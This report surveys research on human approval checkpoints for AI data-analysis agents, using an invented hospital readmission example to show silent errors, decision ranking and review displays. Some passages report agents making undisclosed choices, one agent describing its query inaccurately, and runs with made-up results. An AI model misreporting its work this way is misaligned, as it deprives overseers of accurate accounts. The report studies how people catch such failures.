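# Human Sign-Off on the Analytic Decisions of AI Agents

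## What a sign-off checkpoint is and why an AI agent's analysis needs one

A sign-off checkpoint is a point in a data analysis where a person must approve a choice before it becomes final. Here, the analyst is an AI agent, a system that takes a question and a dataset, plans an analysis of several steps, and writes and runs the code. The agent makes many analytic decisions, which are choices that the question leaves open and that can change the result, such as which rows to leave out or which statistical model to fit. It makes these decisions quickly, and the person who asked the question may see little besides the final number. A checkpoint shows some of them to a reviewer, who approves, changes or rejects them.

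### From a question to a result

The agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) are fairly typical. Each one received a dataset, a hypothesis in plain language and a definition of the quantity to estimate. Using a Python session, a command line and a file editor, it repeatedly wrote code, ran it, read the output and decided what to do next. After at most 250 messages or an hour, it handed over a script and a written report, with an estimate, a confidence interval and a verdict on the hypothesis. No person checked the work along the way. The agent decided how to clean the data, transform variables and handle missing values, and it chose the covariates (the other variables that an analysis adjusts for) and the estimator.

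A run like this leaves a long record, and the agent's decisions are somewhere in it. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for following data science agents. The log it reads contains the agent's reasoning, tool calls, code, warnings, error messages, and intermediate outputs such as dataset summaries. Before building the tool, the researchers interviewed seven data scientists, two of whom suggested that an agent should consult them before doing something that might have unintended results.

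In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) used language models to read the scripts and reports of 223 analyses of one dataset, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams, and mark every piece of code that embodied a choice. The models marked 3,946 decision points, or about 18 per analysis. Between 7 and 9% were what the paper calls silent decisions, which are in the code but not mentioned in the report. That percentage is uncertain, because using a different model to do the reading roughly doubled it in one comparison, and Balaji and colleagues have not established which result is closer to the truth. Even at 8%, a typical analysis has one or two choices that nobody could learn about from the report.

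The table sorts the decisions into eight kinds. Its right-hand column comes from an invented study in which a hospital wants to know whether a follow-up phone call after discharge keeps patients from being readmitted. This report calls that study the readmission example.

| Kind of decision | A choice in the readmission example |
|---|---|
| Outcome definition | Count returns within 30 days or within 90 |
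| Exclusions | Keep or leave out patients who had always planned to return, for a second operation say |
| Missing values | Drop patients with no severity score, keep them, or estimate the score |
| Joins | Match the call list to the admissions list by patient or by hospital stay |
| Transformations | Use age in years or in bands |
| Covariates | Adjust for age and ward, or for nothing |
| Model | Subtract one percentage from the other, or fit a logistic regression |
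| Weighting | Count every patient equally, or give more weight to groups that the data under-represent |

### What the reviewer can answer

At a checkpoint, the agent either stops until the reviewer answers or keeps working while its result is held for review. Software that can stop an agent in this way already exists. *Human in the loop*, a documentation page for LangChain's agent-building software, describes a component that checks each tool call the agent proposes against a policy. If the policy requires review, the component halts the run, saves its state and resumes once a person has decided. The person can approve the action, edit it, or reject it with feedback. If the agent has asked the user a question, the person can answer it with a "respond" option.

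For analytic decisions the useful set of answers is almost the same:

- Approve: the decision stands and the agent goes on.
- Change: the reviewer replaces the decision with another, for example "keep the patients who have no severity score".
- Reject: the decision falls, and the agent has to propose something else.
- Ask: the reviewer wants to know something first, such as how many patients an exclusion removes and from which group. The decision does not stand while the question is open. (This runs the opposite way from LangChain's "respond", where the person answers the agent.)

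A policy on tool calls can detect when an agent is about to write a file or query a database, but it can miss an analytic decision. The decision may be one line in a two-hundred-line script, and the tool call that runs the script looks the same with or without that line. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which decisions need sign-off, and the agent has to flag them.

### Errors and defensible options

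A reviewer should handle errors and defensible options differently. An error is a decision that is wrong given the data and the question, and a reviewer who finds one can explain why it is wrong. A defensible option is one of several choices that competent analysts could each justify, so the reviewer has to pick one and give reasons for it, or ask for the result under each.

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) give a made-up example of an error in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* An online seller wants to know how many distinct products bought in November were later returned. The AI assistant answers 5 instead of 2 because it adds up the units returned rather than counting products. The analyst skims the explanation and the code and accepts the answer. His prompt said "items", which could mean either units or products, so only someone who knows what he meant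 can spot the mistake.

The standard reference on defensible options is a study of human analysts, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018). Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same data on 146,028 player-referee pairs and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31 (1 means no difference and 2 means the odds double). Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of covariates.

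The range makes the disagreement look slightly worse than it was, because the two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, had very wide confidence intervals. The other 27 lie between 0.89 and 1.71. Still, nine of the 29 teams would have given a client a different answer from the other 20.

Silberzahn and colleagues checked in several ways whether the results differed because some teams did bad work. The teams rated each other's methods before they knew the results, and the highly rated analyses had a median estimate of 1.31, against 1.28 for the rest. Statistical expertise did not explain the spread either. A reviewer who checked all 29 analyses for errors would probably have removed a few oddities and left most of the disagreement in place.

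A better objection is that the teams were not all answering the same question. "More likely" can refer to the raw difference in red cards, or to the difference between players who are alike in position, age and so on. Three teams used no covariates apart from the number of games and one used seven, and it is hard to believe they had the same comparison in mind. That surely accounts for some of the spread, and it is a reason to have a person sign off on the question itself. But results can vary even when the question is fixed. Bertran and colleagues set the quantity to estimate in advance to rule out this explanation, and had a separate AI auditor discard runs with clear faults such as made-up results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. On a question about television news and political views, the results of the runs that passed differed even in the direction of the effect. The auditor is a language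 model too and will have missed some errors, but good analysts differ on most of the choices behind the spread (how many covariates, which regression method, how to compute standard errors).

Sometimes a single choice accounts for nearly all the variation in agents' results. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses on the same ten years of stock market data. For the trend in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Among agents that used the same measure of volume, either dollars or number of shares, the span was at most 0.25 points. The spread hardly changed after AI reviewers commented on every report and the agents revised their work, as one would expect if there was little to correct. Both measures are reasonable, so someone has to decide which one suits the purpose of the analysis.

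The two categories aren't always easy to separate. Ten of the soccer teams had adjusted for a player's club or league. Another team's leader noticed that this adjustment might be why some teams found no significant effect, and an argument followed about whether it was defensible. The data recorded each player's club and league only at the time of collection, but counted red cards from his whole career. The coordinators asked the ten teams to rerun their models without the two variables, then let each team decide which version to keep. Whether the adjustment was an error depended on how the data were collected, which an agent that has only the data file may have no way of knowing.

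### An error that raises no warning

The same kind of background knowledge decides the readmission example. All of the following is invented. The hospital has 4,000 patients leaving its wards and draws lots to decide whom to call. It calls 2,000, of whom 360 return within 30 days. Of the 2,000 it does not call, 400 return. The rates are 18.0% and 20.0%, a difference of −2.0 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two proportions is

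$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With proportions of 0.18 and 0.20 and 2,000 in each group, the square root is 0.0124 and the margin is 2.4 points. The interval runs from −4.4 to +0.4 points, which includes zero, so the calls may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

Now suppose that, while preparing the data, the agent removes the 400 patients who have no severity score and does not mention them in its report.

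| Patients | Called | Not called | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 360 of 2,000 (18.0%) | 400 of 2,000 (20.0%) | −2.0 (−4.4 to +0.4) |
| The 400 with no score | 112 of 280 (40.0%) | 48 of 120 (40.0%) | 0.0 |
| The 3,600 that remain | 248 of 1,720 (14.4%) | 352 of 1,880 (18.7%) | −4.3 (−6.7 to −1.9) |

The apparent effect has more than doubled, and the interval no longer includes zero. The middle row shows that patients without a score return at a very high rate, 40%, whether or not they were called. They make up 14% of the called group but only 6% of the other group, so removing them lowers the called group's rate by 3.6 points and the other group's by 1.3. The exclusion alone produces the extra 2.3 points of apparent benefit.

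Excluding patients without a score is an error here, rather than a defensible way of handling missing values, because of how the scores came to be missing. In this hospital, a clinic records the score at a visit after discharge. Frail patients often miss that visit, and the callers excuse some of them from it. Drawing lots had made the two groups alike, but the exclusion undoes that by removing more frail patients from one group than from the other. If nurses had instead picked whom to call and the score dated from admission, the called group would have contained more frail patients from the start. The same line of code, comparing only patients with a score, would then be a reasonable choice, provided the report said so.

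Nothing in the run would alert anyone. Software stops or gives a warning when it can't carry out an instruction, for instance because a file or column is missing. But deleting the rows with an empty cell is an ordinary instruction, and the next step runs just as well on a table of 3,600 patients as on one of 4,000. Both percentages look plausible, and the interval is no wider than before, so its width gives no sign that a tenth of the patients are missing.

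A silent error is one that lets the code run and produces a plausible result. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited a current agent and found that most of its failures were silent errors. In one case, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it merged the tables without specifying how to match their rows. The result was a tidy 25-row table that paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other. In another case, a join that keeps only the rows with a match in both tables dropped a whole year of data. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a silent error that is harder to catch after reading the agent's explanation, because the agent wrote that it excluded trial accounts when the query it ran included them.

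Carefully reading the output may not be enough to catch an agent's mistakes. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), the weakest language model tested prepared longitudinal data with scripts that ran without warnings and variables that looked well formed. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with a correct version of the dataset revealed the problems, and reviewers normally don't have a correct version.

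Missing values also matter in real analyses. In the soccer data, Balaji and colleagues found that how an analysis handled players without a skin-tone rating was among the choices most closely linked to its verdict. This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned the choices at random, but a reviewer would want to see this sort of decision.

### Four terms for judging a checkpoint

The catch rate is the share of the errors shown to reviewers that they identify. The false alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that they reject. It has to be reported with the catch rate, because a reviewer who objects to everything will miss very few errors. Deferral is choosing the option the agent favours because the agent favours it, so a reviewer who would have chosen the 30-day window anyway is not deferring. Rubber-stamping is approving a decision without an examination that could have led to rejection,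 even if the decision is sound.

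## Choosing which decisions need approval and when the agent should stop

Balaji and colleagues count about 18 decisions in an analysis. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each would need four and a half hours, which is much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Most decisions therefore have to go through without sign-off. Whoever picks the few that get it should consider how much each decision affects the result and how much it depends on knowledge the agent lacks.

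### Ranking the decisions

An agent can measure how far a decision moves the result by rerunning the analysis with a different choice. Multiverse analysis does this systematically, repeating the analysis on every version of the dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a published finding that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original analysis used one version of the data and got a significant result (p = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues identified five processing choices that could have been made differently, such as whether to count a woman who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" as single. The consistent combinations of these choices produced 120 versions of the first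 study's data, and only 7 gave a significant result.

For sign-off, the same idea gives a procedure:

1. List the decisions. Take them from the code, since the report may leave some out, and count the rows before and after every step, because a fall in the count reveals an exclusion.
2. Write down at least one plausible alternative for each decision. Independent runs by a few other agents are a cheap source, as agents often choose differently on the same data.
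3. Rerun the analysis with one decision changed at a time, and record how far the result moves.
4. Note what a person would have to know to make each decision well, and whether the agent's files contain it.
5. Put the decisions that move the result and need outside knowledge at the top.

With 18 decisions and two options for each, a full multiverse has 262,144 analyses, while changing one decision at a time takes 18 reruns. This shortcut can miss two choices that matter only in combination, so it makes sense to run every combination of the three or four decisions that affect the result most afterwards. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that options which are fine separately can be indefensible together, such as a strict rule for removing outliers and a complex model in a small sample.

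Short and colleagues also ask whether defensible options are equivalent, meaning that they can reasonably replace each other. A person should choose when the options answer different questions, but has little to add when they are equivalent.

The table applies the procedure to the readmission example. The agent has dropped the 400 patients with no severity score and reports that the calls lowered readmissions by 4.3 percentage points. Each row changes one of the agent's decisions and keeps the rest. All the figures are invented.

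| Decision | Agent's choice | Alternative | Difference under the alternative (95% interval) | Shift in points | What the data file does not contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Drop patients with no score | Keep them | −2.0 (−4.4 to +0.4) | 2.3 | How and when the hospital records the score |
| Outcome definition | Returns within 30 days | Returns within 90 days | −5.0 (−7.9 to −2.1) | 0.7 | What the hospital will use the answer for |
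| Covariates | Adjust for nothing | Adjust for age and ward | −4.1 (−6.5 to −1.7) | 0.2 | How the hospital chose whom to call |
| Exclusions | Keep patients with planned returns | Leave them out | −4.4 (−6.7 to −2.2) | 0.1 | Whether staff marked returns as planned before discharge |
| Model | Subtract one percentage from the other | Logistic regression, converted back to percentage points | −4.3 (−6.7 to −1.9) | 0.0 | Nothing relevant |

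The decision about how to handle missing scores ranks first on both counts, and it is the only one here that changes whether the interval includes zero. The choice of model ranks last. A logistic regression with no covariates reproduces the two groups' percentages exactly, so the options are equivalent and nobody needs to approve the choice.

A person should also approve the outcome definition because returns within 30 days and within 90 days are different quantities, and the hospital may care about only one of them. Even if the two results had agreed, the hospital would still have to say which one it wanted. Decisions that define the question should therefore go to a person whatever the reruns show.

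A small shift can also mislead when nobody has listed the right alternative. In Gu and colleagues' online seller example, the agent counted returned units when the seller wanted distinct products. Reruns that varied the date range or the handling of duplicates would all have repeated that mistake. And reruns don't show which option is correct. The hospital's table would look the same if the scores had gone missing in a way that made dropping those patients reasonable.

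Reruns also create a risk that a reviewer will see the result under each option and choose the option whose result they prefer. The agent can reduce this risk by reporting how much each option changes the result, but not in which direction, until the reviewer has decided.

### What a checkpoint is worth

A ranking puts decisions in order but doesn't tell anyone where to stop. For errors, a rough calculation can. Let $p$ be the chance that the decision is wrong, $c$ the catch rate, $L$ the loss if a wrong decision stands, and $t$ the time a review takes, with $L$ and $t$ both in hours. Without a checkpoint, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, the reviewer catches a share $c$ of the errors, so the expected loss falls to $p(1-c)L$, and the review costs $t$. The value of the checkpoint is the difference:

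$$V = p \times c \times L - t$$

Suppose one decision in ten is wrong, each wrong one wastes 40 hours of staff time, and a review takes 15 minutes. If reviewers catch half of the errors, each review saves a net average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 − 0.25 = 1.75 hours. If they catch a tenth, it saves nine minutes. At a catch rate of 6.25%, reviews take as much time as they save. Measured catch rates vary widely, so nobody should assume the higher rate without testing.

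The formula leaves out the harm reviewers do when they overrule a sound decision. If $f$ is the false alarm rate and $F$ is the number of hours lost to each false alarm, the checkpoint's value falls by $(1-p) \times f \times F$. With a false alarm rate of 10% and two hours lost to each false alarm, that is 0.18 hours. This lowers the value of the checkpoint with the low catch rate to −0.03 hours, so the hospital would do slightly better without it.

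Both parts of the ranking appear in this formula. A decision that hardly changes the result has a small $L$, and one that depends on knowledge the agent lacks has a large $p$. For the missing scores, the agent is mostly guessing, so $p$ might be 0.5. With a catch rate of 0.5 and the same $L$ and $t$, and ignoring false alarms, that checkpoint is worth 9.75 hours. But the catch rate depends on the reviewer. A nurse from the clinic that records the scores could probably spot the error in a minute, while a statistician from outside the hospital might never see it.

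The formula fits less well when the agent is choosing between defensible options, because there is no error to catch. The nearest equivalent of $p$ is the chance that the hospital would have wanted the other option, and $L$ is then the loss from acting on an answer to a question the hospital didn't ask. That loss can be large, and asking the hospital which option it wants often takes only a minute.

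The timing of a stop affects these quantities too. A late stop gives the reviewer more information, which should raise the catch rate, but some of the work may need redoing. An agent that finishes an analysis within an hour can redo it quickly, so there's less reason to stop it early than to stop a human analyst who needs a month.

### Approving a plan before the run

Many systems show the user a plan first, while it is still easy to change. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested how well people work with such a plan. They recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. Each person worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation, including exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards. About half of the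 participants could edit its plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Separately, about half approved each action before the agent carried it out, and could correct the agent in words or specify a different action. Combining these two conditions gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. Editing lowered the sound plans' average quality from the top score of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task and group. In the alarm task, the agent produced the right result for 95% and 89% of participants in the two groups without editing, compared with 75% and 82% in the groups with editing. People changed plans that were already right, which is the harm from false alarms described in the previous section.

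Editing the plan helped only a little with the currency task. The user wanted two trades, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a trade when participants had to accept the plan. When they could edit it, 10 to 13% got the right result. A tutorial had explained the format to everyone, but most didn't notice the problem or didn't fix it.

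He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. Averaged over the two groups without editing, about 13% of answers expressed distrust for flawed and sound plans alike, so the answers did not distinguish good plans from bad ones on average. Some of the trust in flawed plans was reasonable, because one of those plans still led to the right result about three times in four. But the currency plan never worked without editing, and at least 80% of participants trusted it. He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they were plausible, with a clear, logical structure that covered most of what the task required.

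The participants were crowd workers doing household tasks, and analysts reading a plan in their own field may well do better. Stronger agents will write fewer flawed plans, so reviewers will have fewer errors to catch and more sound plans that they could make worse.

In data analysis, even better reviewers couldn't approve every decision in advance, because some decisions arise only after the plan is written. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) quotes the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who observed that different choices about exclusions and other steps "could well have occurred with different data". In the readmission example, nobody may know that 400 severity scores are missing until the agent opens the file. The hospital's approved plan might say only that the agent will "handle missing values", which could mean dropping those patients or estimating their scores.

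A plan can partly deal with this by including conditions for stopping, such as "ask before removing more than 2% of patients". People also need to be able to change the plan while the agent is carrying it out. In the study by He and colleagues, participants could not revise the plan once execution had begun, so anyone who noticed the missing currency trade at that point could not add a step for it.

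### Stopping at each step or phase

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared stopping at steps, stopping at phases and not stopping at all. They first watched 15 people analyse data using ChatGPT with a plugin that ran its code. Of the 301 prompts these people wrote, 106 tried to steer the model, and 36 corrected an assumption it had made. People lost track of the long conversations and wanted an undo button. The researchers then built three tools on GPT-4 Turbo:

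- The conversational tool lists its assumptions and actions, which the user can't edit, then immediately writes and runs code for the whole task. To change anything, the user has to write another prompt.
- The stepwise tool divides the task into subgoals. For each one, it shows assumptions about the data paired with the actions that follow from them, and the user can edit, reorder, add or delete them. It then writes and runs the code for that subgoal before proposing the next.
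- The phasewise tool covers the whole task in three phases. It shows the columns it considers relevant, with assumptions about each column and about the output. Next comes a plan in plain language with some optional steps, and then the code with its result. The user can edit the assumptions, the plan and the code.

An assumption might be about a column's data type, its units or whether its values follow a consistent format. The stepwise and phasewise tools also had a side panel where users could ask about the code or explore the data without disturbing the main analysis.

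Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks on each of the three tools. The researchers took the six tasks from a benchmark and altered them so that the AI would fail, and it failed all ten trial runs of each task on each tool. One task was to find the five most highly rated Nivea products, and the AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean the ratings column properly. Participants had 15 minutes per task and knew their job was to find the AI's mistakes. When they said they had finished, the experimenter checked the answer and gave a hint if a problem remained.

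| | Conversational | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed after a participant said the task was finished | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time on a completed task | 9.1 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 11.0 minutes |

The differences in hints and time were not statistically significant, and failures were too rare to compare. However, people reported significantly more control with the stepwise and phasewise tools, and found it easier to intervene and to verify the results. They also felt more overwhelmed by information with the phasewise tool than with the conversational one.

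Participants said 31 times across the 108 tasks that they had finished when an error remained. They were experienced and looking for mistakes, and every task contained some, so ordinary reviewers may well do worse. Participants needed the fewest hints with the stepwise tool, and a larger study might confirm an advantage. For now, the sense of control is the better-supported benefit, but it doesn't show that people catch more errors. It's also unclear whether the stops produced it, because the conversational tool had no side panel and didn't let people edit code, and many participants were frustrated that they couldn't edit.

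The participants' comments suggest what step-by-step approval misses. One felt "less need for validation" at the end after inspecting every step, although steps that look fine separately can still add up to a wrong answer. Several disliked not knowing what the next step would be. Kazemitabaar and colleagues call the underlying problem premature commitment, meaning that users have to make a choice before they can see what it leads to. In the readmission example, "remove 400 patients with no severity score" looks like routine cleaning when the agent proposes it, and its effect of 2.3 points appears only once there is a result.

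When a participant changed an early step, the tool regenerated everything after it and discarded later edits, so some people avoided making corrections. A checkpoint should therefore let the reviewer reopen an earlier decision without losing later decisions that don't depend on it.

In He and colleagues' experiment, step approval did catch some execution errors that plan approval could not. The plan for the Japan trip was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request when carrying it out. Only 3 to 6% of participants got a correct result when the agent ran by itself, compared with 22 to 23% when they approved each action. This was the only task where step approval significantly improved the outcome, and even here more than three quarters of participants got a wrong result.

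Stopping once per phase means fewer interruptions, which helps because people tire of frequent requests. (A reviewer can also steer a long run continuously, as the next section describes.) *Towards automated data analysis* (Rodis, 2026) describes a search for electricity theft among 1.2 million accounts in Greece. A language model proposed ways of grouping the accounts, wrote the code and interpreted the results, and a person checked its output between stages. The corrections that Rodis describes were about using the graphics processor, saving memory and formatting the report correctly. The model also chose a rule for flagging suspicious accounts, in which each method cast a vote against the accounts in its riskiest 20% of clusters. A cutoff of 10% would have flagged different households. A stop between stages lets the reviewer question such a choice, but slow code and the wrong file format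 are much easier to notice.

A phase stop works better when the agent asks the reviewer a specific question. For the hospital, a good time to stop is after the agent prepares the data and before it compares readmissions. The agent can report that it is about to drop 14% of the patients who were called and 6% of the others. In a randomized study, a gap like that is a warning sign, and the reviewer can respond to it without knowing which choice makes the calls look better. The reviewer can't yet tell how much the exclusion matters or whether the agent will choose a sensible model later.

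### Holding the result for review

Some participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study wanted to see a result before they corrected anything, or as one put it, to "see the result first and then trim it". Approving the plan seemed pointless to another, who expected errors in the code even when the plan looked reasonable. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest letting the AI attempt the whole task first and then giving the user many places to intervene. For agents that act in the world, He and colleagues similarly suggest running the plan in a simulation and letting the user decide from the outcome where to get involved.

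Stopping for approval after a first run suits data analysis, because that run usually changes nothing outside the agent's workspace. It also makes the multiverse ranking possible, since the agent needs a first result to measure shifts against. Decisions that came up only after the agent saw the data are also in the code by then, so the ranking can include them.

A late review also has weaknesses. If the agent leaves a decision out of its report and nobody reads the code, the reviewer won't know there was anything to approve. The reviewer also already knows the result and may examine it more closely if it is unwelcome. And a late review can't prevent the agent from overwriting a source file or emailing the figures to the board, so the agent needs to stop for approval before actions like those.

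### A system with four gates

An agent can also stop at different points for different reasons. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that estimates how likely part of a structure, such as a column, is to fail. The user describes the problem in ordinary language. Language models then set it up, choose one of three types of method and write code, and conventional software computes the probability. The first-order reliability method (FORM) is fast and approximates the boundary between safety and failure with a flat surface. Monte Carlo simulation draws many random cases and counts the failures. The third type, advanced sampling, is for very rare failures.

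The system pauses at up to four gates:

| Gate | When the system pauses | What the user can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The problem description is incomplete or ambiguous | Supply the missing information; the system asks again if necessary |
| Type of method | The system has recommended one of the three types | Accept it or switch to another |
| Specific method | The user has confirmed advanced sampling | Pick one of the advanced methods |
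| Refinement | A first FORM analysis has finished | Accept a more accurate method and rerun, or decline and end the analysis |

The user can also ask a question at any gate. The system answers it and then presents the same gate again, so a question never counts as approval.

At the clarification gate, users supply information that the system lacks, such as the load on a column. The gate for the type of method is harder to defend. Jeon and colleagues built the system for people without expertise in reliability analysis, but at this gate those people have to judge a technical recommendation. The recommendation is often wrong. The system picked the reference type on 13 of 20 test problems, which makes $p$ about 0.35, although 20 problems are too few for a precise estimate. Users who lack the expertise to disagree will have a catch rate close to zero, so the gate will be of very little use however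 large $p$ is.

On one test problem, a bridge girder, the system recommended FORM, which ran without trouble but gave a failure probability of 0.12%. The reference value was 2.3%, about 19 times as high. The refinement gate exists partly for silent errors like this, since it offers a second method after the first result. Jeon and colleagues didn't use that gate in their tests, so they don't know how much it helps. They also report no trial with users.

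When the calculation takes little compute, the system could better handle the choice of method by running both FORM and a Monte Carlo simulation and stopping only if they disagree. For the bridge girder, the reference simulation needed just 30,000 evaluations of a formula. The reviewer would have seen a conflict between 0.12% and 2.3%, which anyone would want an expert to look at, instead of a question about methods. Running both methods is a very small multiverse analysis. It takes much more compute for rare failures, where simulation can need tens of millions of evaluations, and for structures that require a computationally demanding model.

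The hospital could use a similar mix. Before the run, the agent asks the hospital which outcome it cares about and how it chose the patients to call. During data preparation, the agent stops if an exclusion removes a noticeably larger share of one group than of the other. After the run, it holds the result until someone approves the top-ranked decisions. At 15 minutes each, the three stops take 45 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for approving every decision.

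### How often deployed workflows stop for a person

Stops of any kind seem to be rare in practice. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) studied 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a platform where people connect language models to email, databases and other services with little or no programming. They traced each workflow for up to six steps after a language model to see whether the model's output could reach an outside service, and which steps came in between.

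| What stands between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 167 | 2.8% |
| Automatic checks or branching only | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Neither a person nor a check | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Could not be traced | 372 | 6.2% |

Among the 4,268 workflows where a model's output could reach an outside service, about 3.9% had a person on at least one path between the two. The true share could be higher or lower. Tang and colleagues counted only explicit signs of human control, such as a step labelled "wait for approval", and would miss an approval given by phone. But they counted a workflow as having human control if any path led through a person, even when others did not. Public templates also include many tutorials and demonstrations, and companies may add approvals to the versions they run privately.

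The study is about actions such as sending a message, and only about 7% of the workflows were mainly for data analysis or reporting, so it can't show how often people approve an exclusion or a model. Approval of analytic decisions is probably rarer, because a platform can more easily require approval for an email than for one line of a script.

One of the workflows that Tang and colleagues examine in detail sends a draft to a reviewer by Slack or email. If the reviewer neither approves nor rejects it before time runs out, the request goes to a manager. A checkpoint for analytic decisions also needs a rule for when nobody answers. If the agent simply carries on, the decision stands without approval because the reviewer was too busy to look.

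## What to show the reviewer

When an agent stops for approval, the reviewer has to judge its decision from what is on the screen. That may be a sentence, a line of code, a table or a diagram, and each leaves something out. In the readmission example, the agent decides to remove 400 patients with no severity score, and the table compares seven ways to display that decision.

| Display | What the reviewer sees | What stays hidden |
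|---|---|---|
| Plain-language step | "Removed patients with missing severity scores" | How many patients, from which group, and whether the code did exactly that |
| Code | One line that deletes rows with an empty cell | How many rows it deletes, and whose |
| Intermediate table | 3,600 complete rows | The 400 patients who are no longer there |
| Row counts | 4,000 before, 3,600 after | That 280 of the 400 came from the called group, unless the agent counts each group separately |
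| Graph of operations | A "filter" box between two tables | Steps that the agent should have taken but didn't |
| Warning | "This step may remove too many patients" | Any problem that the warning rules don't cover |
| Alternatives with results | −4.3 points without these patients, −2.0 with them | Which of the two is right |

The hospital's reviewer would learn most from the alternatives and from row counts for each group. But neither shows why the scores are missing, and whether the exclusion is an error depends on the reason.

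### Sentences, code and transcripts

A sentence is the quickest display to read, but a language model writes it, and it may not match what the code does. The agent that reported excluding trial accounts, for example, ran a query that included them. Sentences also tend to leave out the reason for a choice. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a trial version of a spreadsheet agent that paused at each step, described it in words and highlighted the cells it affected. One participant complained that the agent didn't explain why it had picked one option over the others. Four pointed out that they could see the new values but not the calculation behind them. Clicking on cells to read their formulas was impractical for a large range. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what they should question.

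The finished tool, PISTA, shows the formula and the range of cells beside each description and lets the user ask follow-up questions. It pauses when the agent changes data or a calculation, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It groups the smaller operations between pauses into one step, because people found very small steps disruptive and very large ones hard to check.

Sixteen people then tried both PISTA and an ordinary agent. They found 2.12 issues per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the ordinary agent, and their success rates were 0.53 and 0.50. Sabouri and colleagues emphasise that participants understood the task better and felt they shared ownership of the result. That may well be true, but PISTA seems to have helped them find errors only slightly, if at all.

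Code is an exact record of what the agent did, but reading it is hard. For *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who used ChatGPT to analyse data. Six inspected the script afterwards, especially when the findings mattered, but seven of the eight found it difficult to verify. One, who was short of time, checked the major steps and would "cross my fingers" about the rest.

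Giving the reviewer the whole conversation is even less helpful. In *I Need to Find That One Chart*, Gu, Palani and Setlur (2026) asked ten people who work with data to return to a conversation in which an AI had analysed data for them at least a week earlier. Some looked for a chart they remembered, some read from the beginning, and some moved between an overview and the details. The important decisions in such a conversation are spread over many turns, among false starts and dead ends. The participants were looking through their own work, but a reviewer who had no part in the conversation would have no remembered chart to look for, so each decision needs its own entry, with the evidence one click away.

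### Drawing the code as a graph

Xie and colleagues built WaitGPT to spare people from reading raw code. It draws a graph of the analysis while the language model, a version of GPT-4, is still writing the script:

1. A parser reads the new code and picks out the operations on tables, such as loading, filtering, sorting, grouping and merging.
2. Each operation becomes a box that lists its settings, for example which column links two merged tables. Lines connect the boxes in the order in which the data pass through them.
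3. The software runs the code piece by piece, with extra instructions that print the number of rows and columns after each operation.
4. A small picture of the table moves along the line to the next box. It has fewer rows if the operation removed some.

The user can open the table at any point, change a setting in a box, or ask the model about one operation. The script then runs again with the change, and the model doesn't have to rewrite it.

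Twelve postgraduate students tested the tool on ten short analyses of employee and flight data, six of which contained a mistake. Each student judged five analyses with the graph and five with a code-only version of the same interface, so six students judged each analysis in each condition. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Xie and colleagues report.

| The mistake | Right judgements with the graph, out of 6 | Right judgements with code only, out of 6 |
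|---|---|---|
| Sorted values stored as text | 5 | 2 |
| Left out a grouping condition | 3 | 3 |
| Left out a filter | 4 | 5 |
| Left duplicates in the employee data | 3 | 3 |
| Left duplicates in the flight data | 4 | 3 |
| Combined the data with the wrong logic | 5 | 5 |
| **All six** | **24 of 36** | **21 of 36** |

The students' catch rate was 67% with the graph and 58% without it. They raised no false alarms on the sound analyses with the graph, and one in 24 judgements without it. With so few students, the difference in catch rates could easily be due to chance, particularly as the researchers didn't balance the groups for skill in data analysis.

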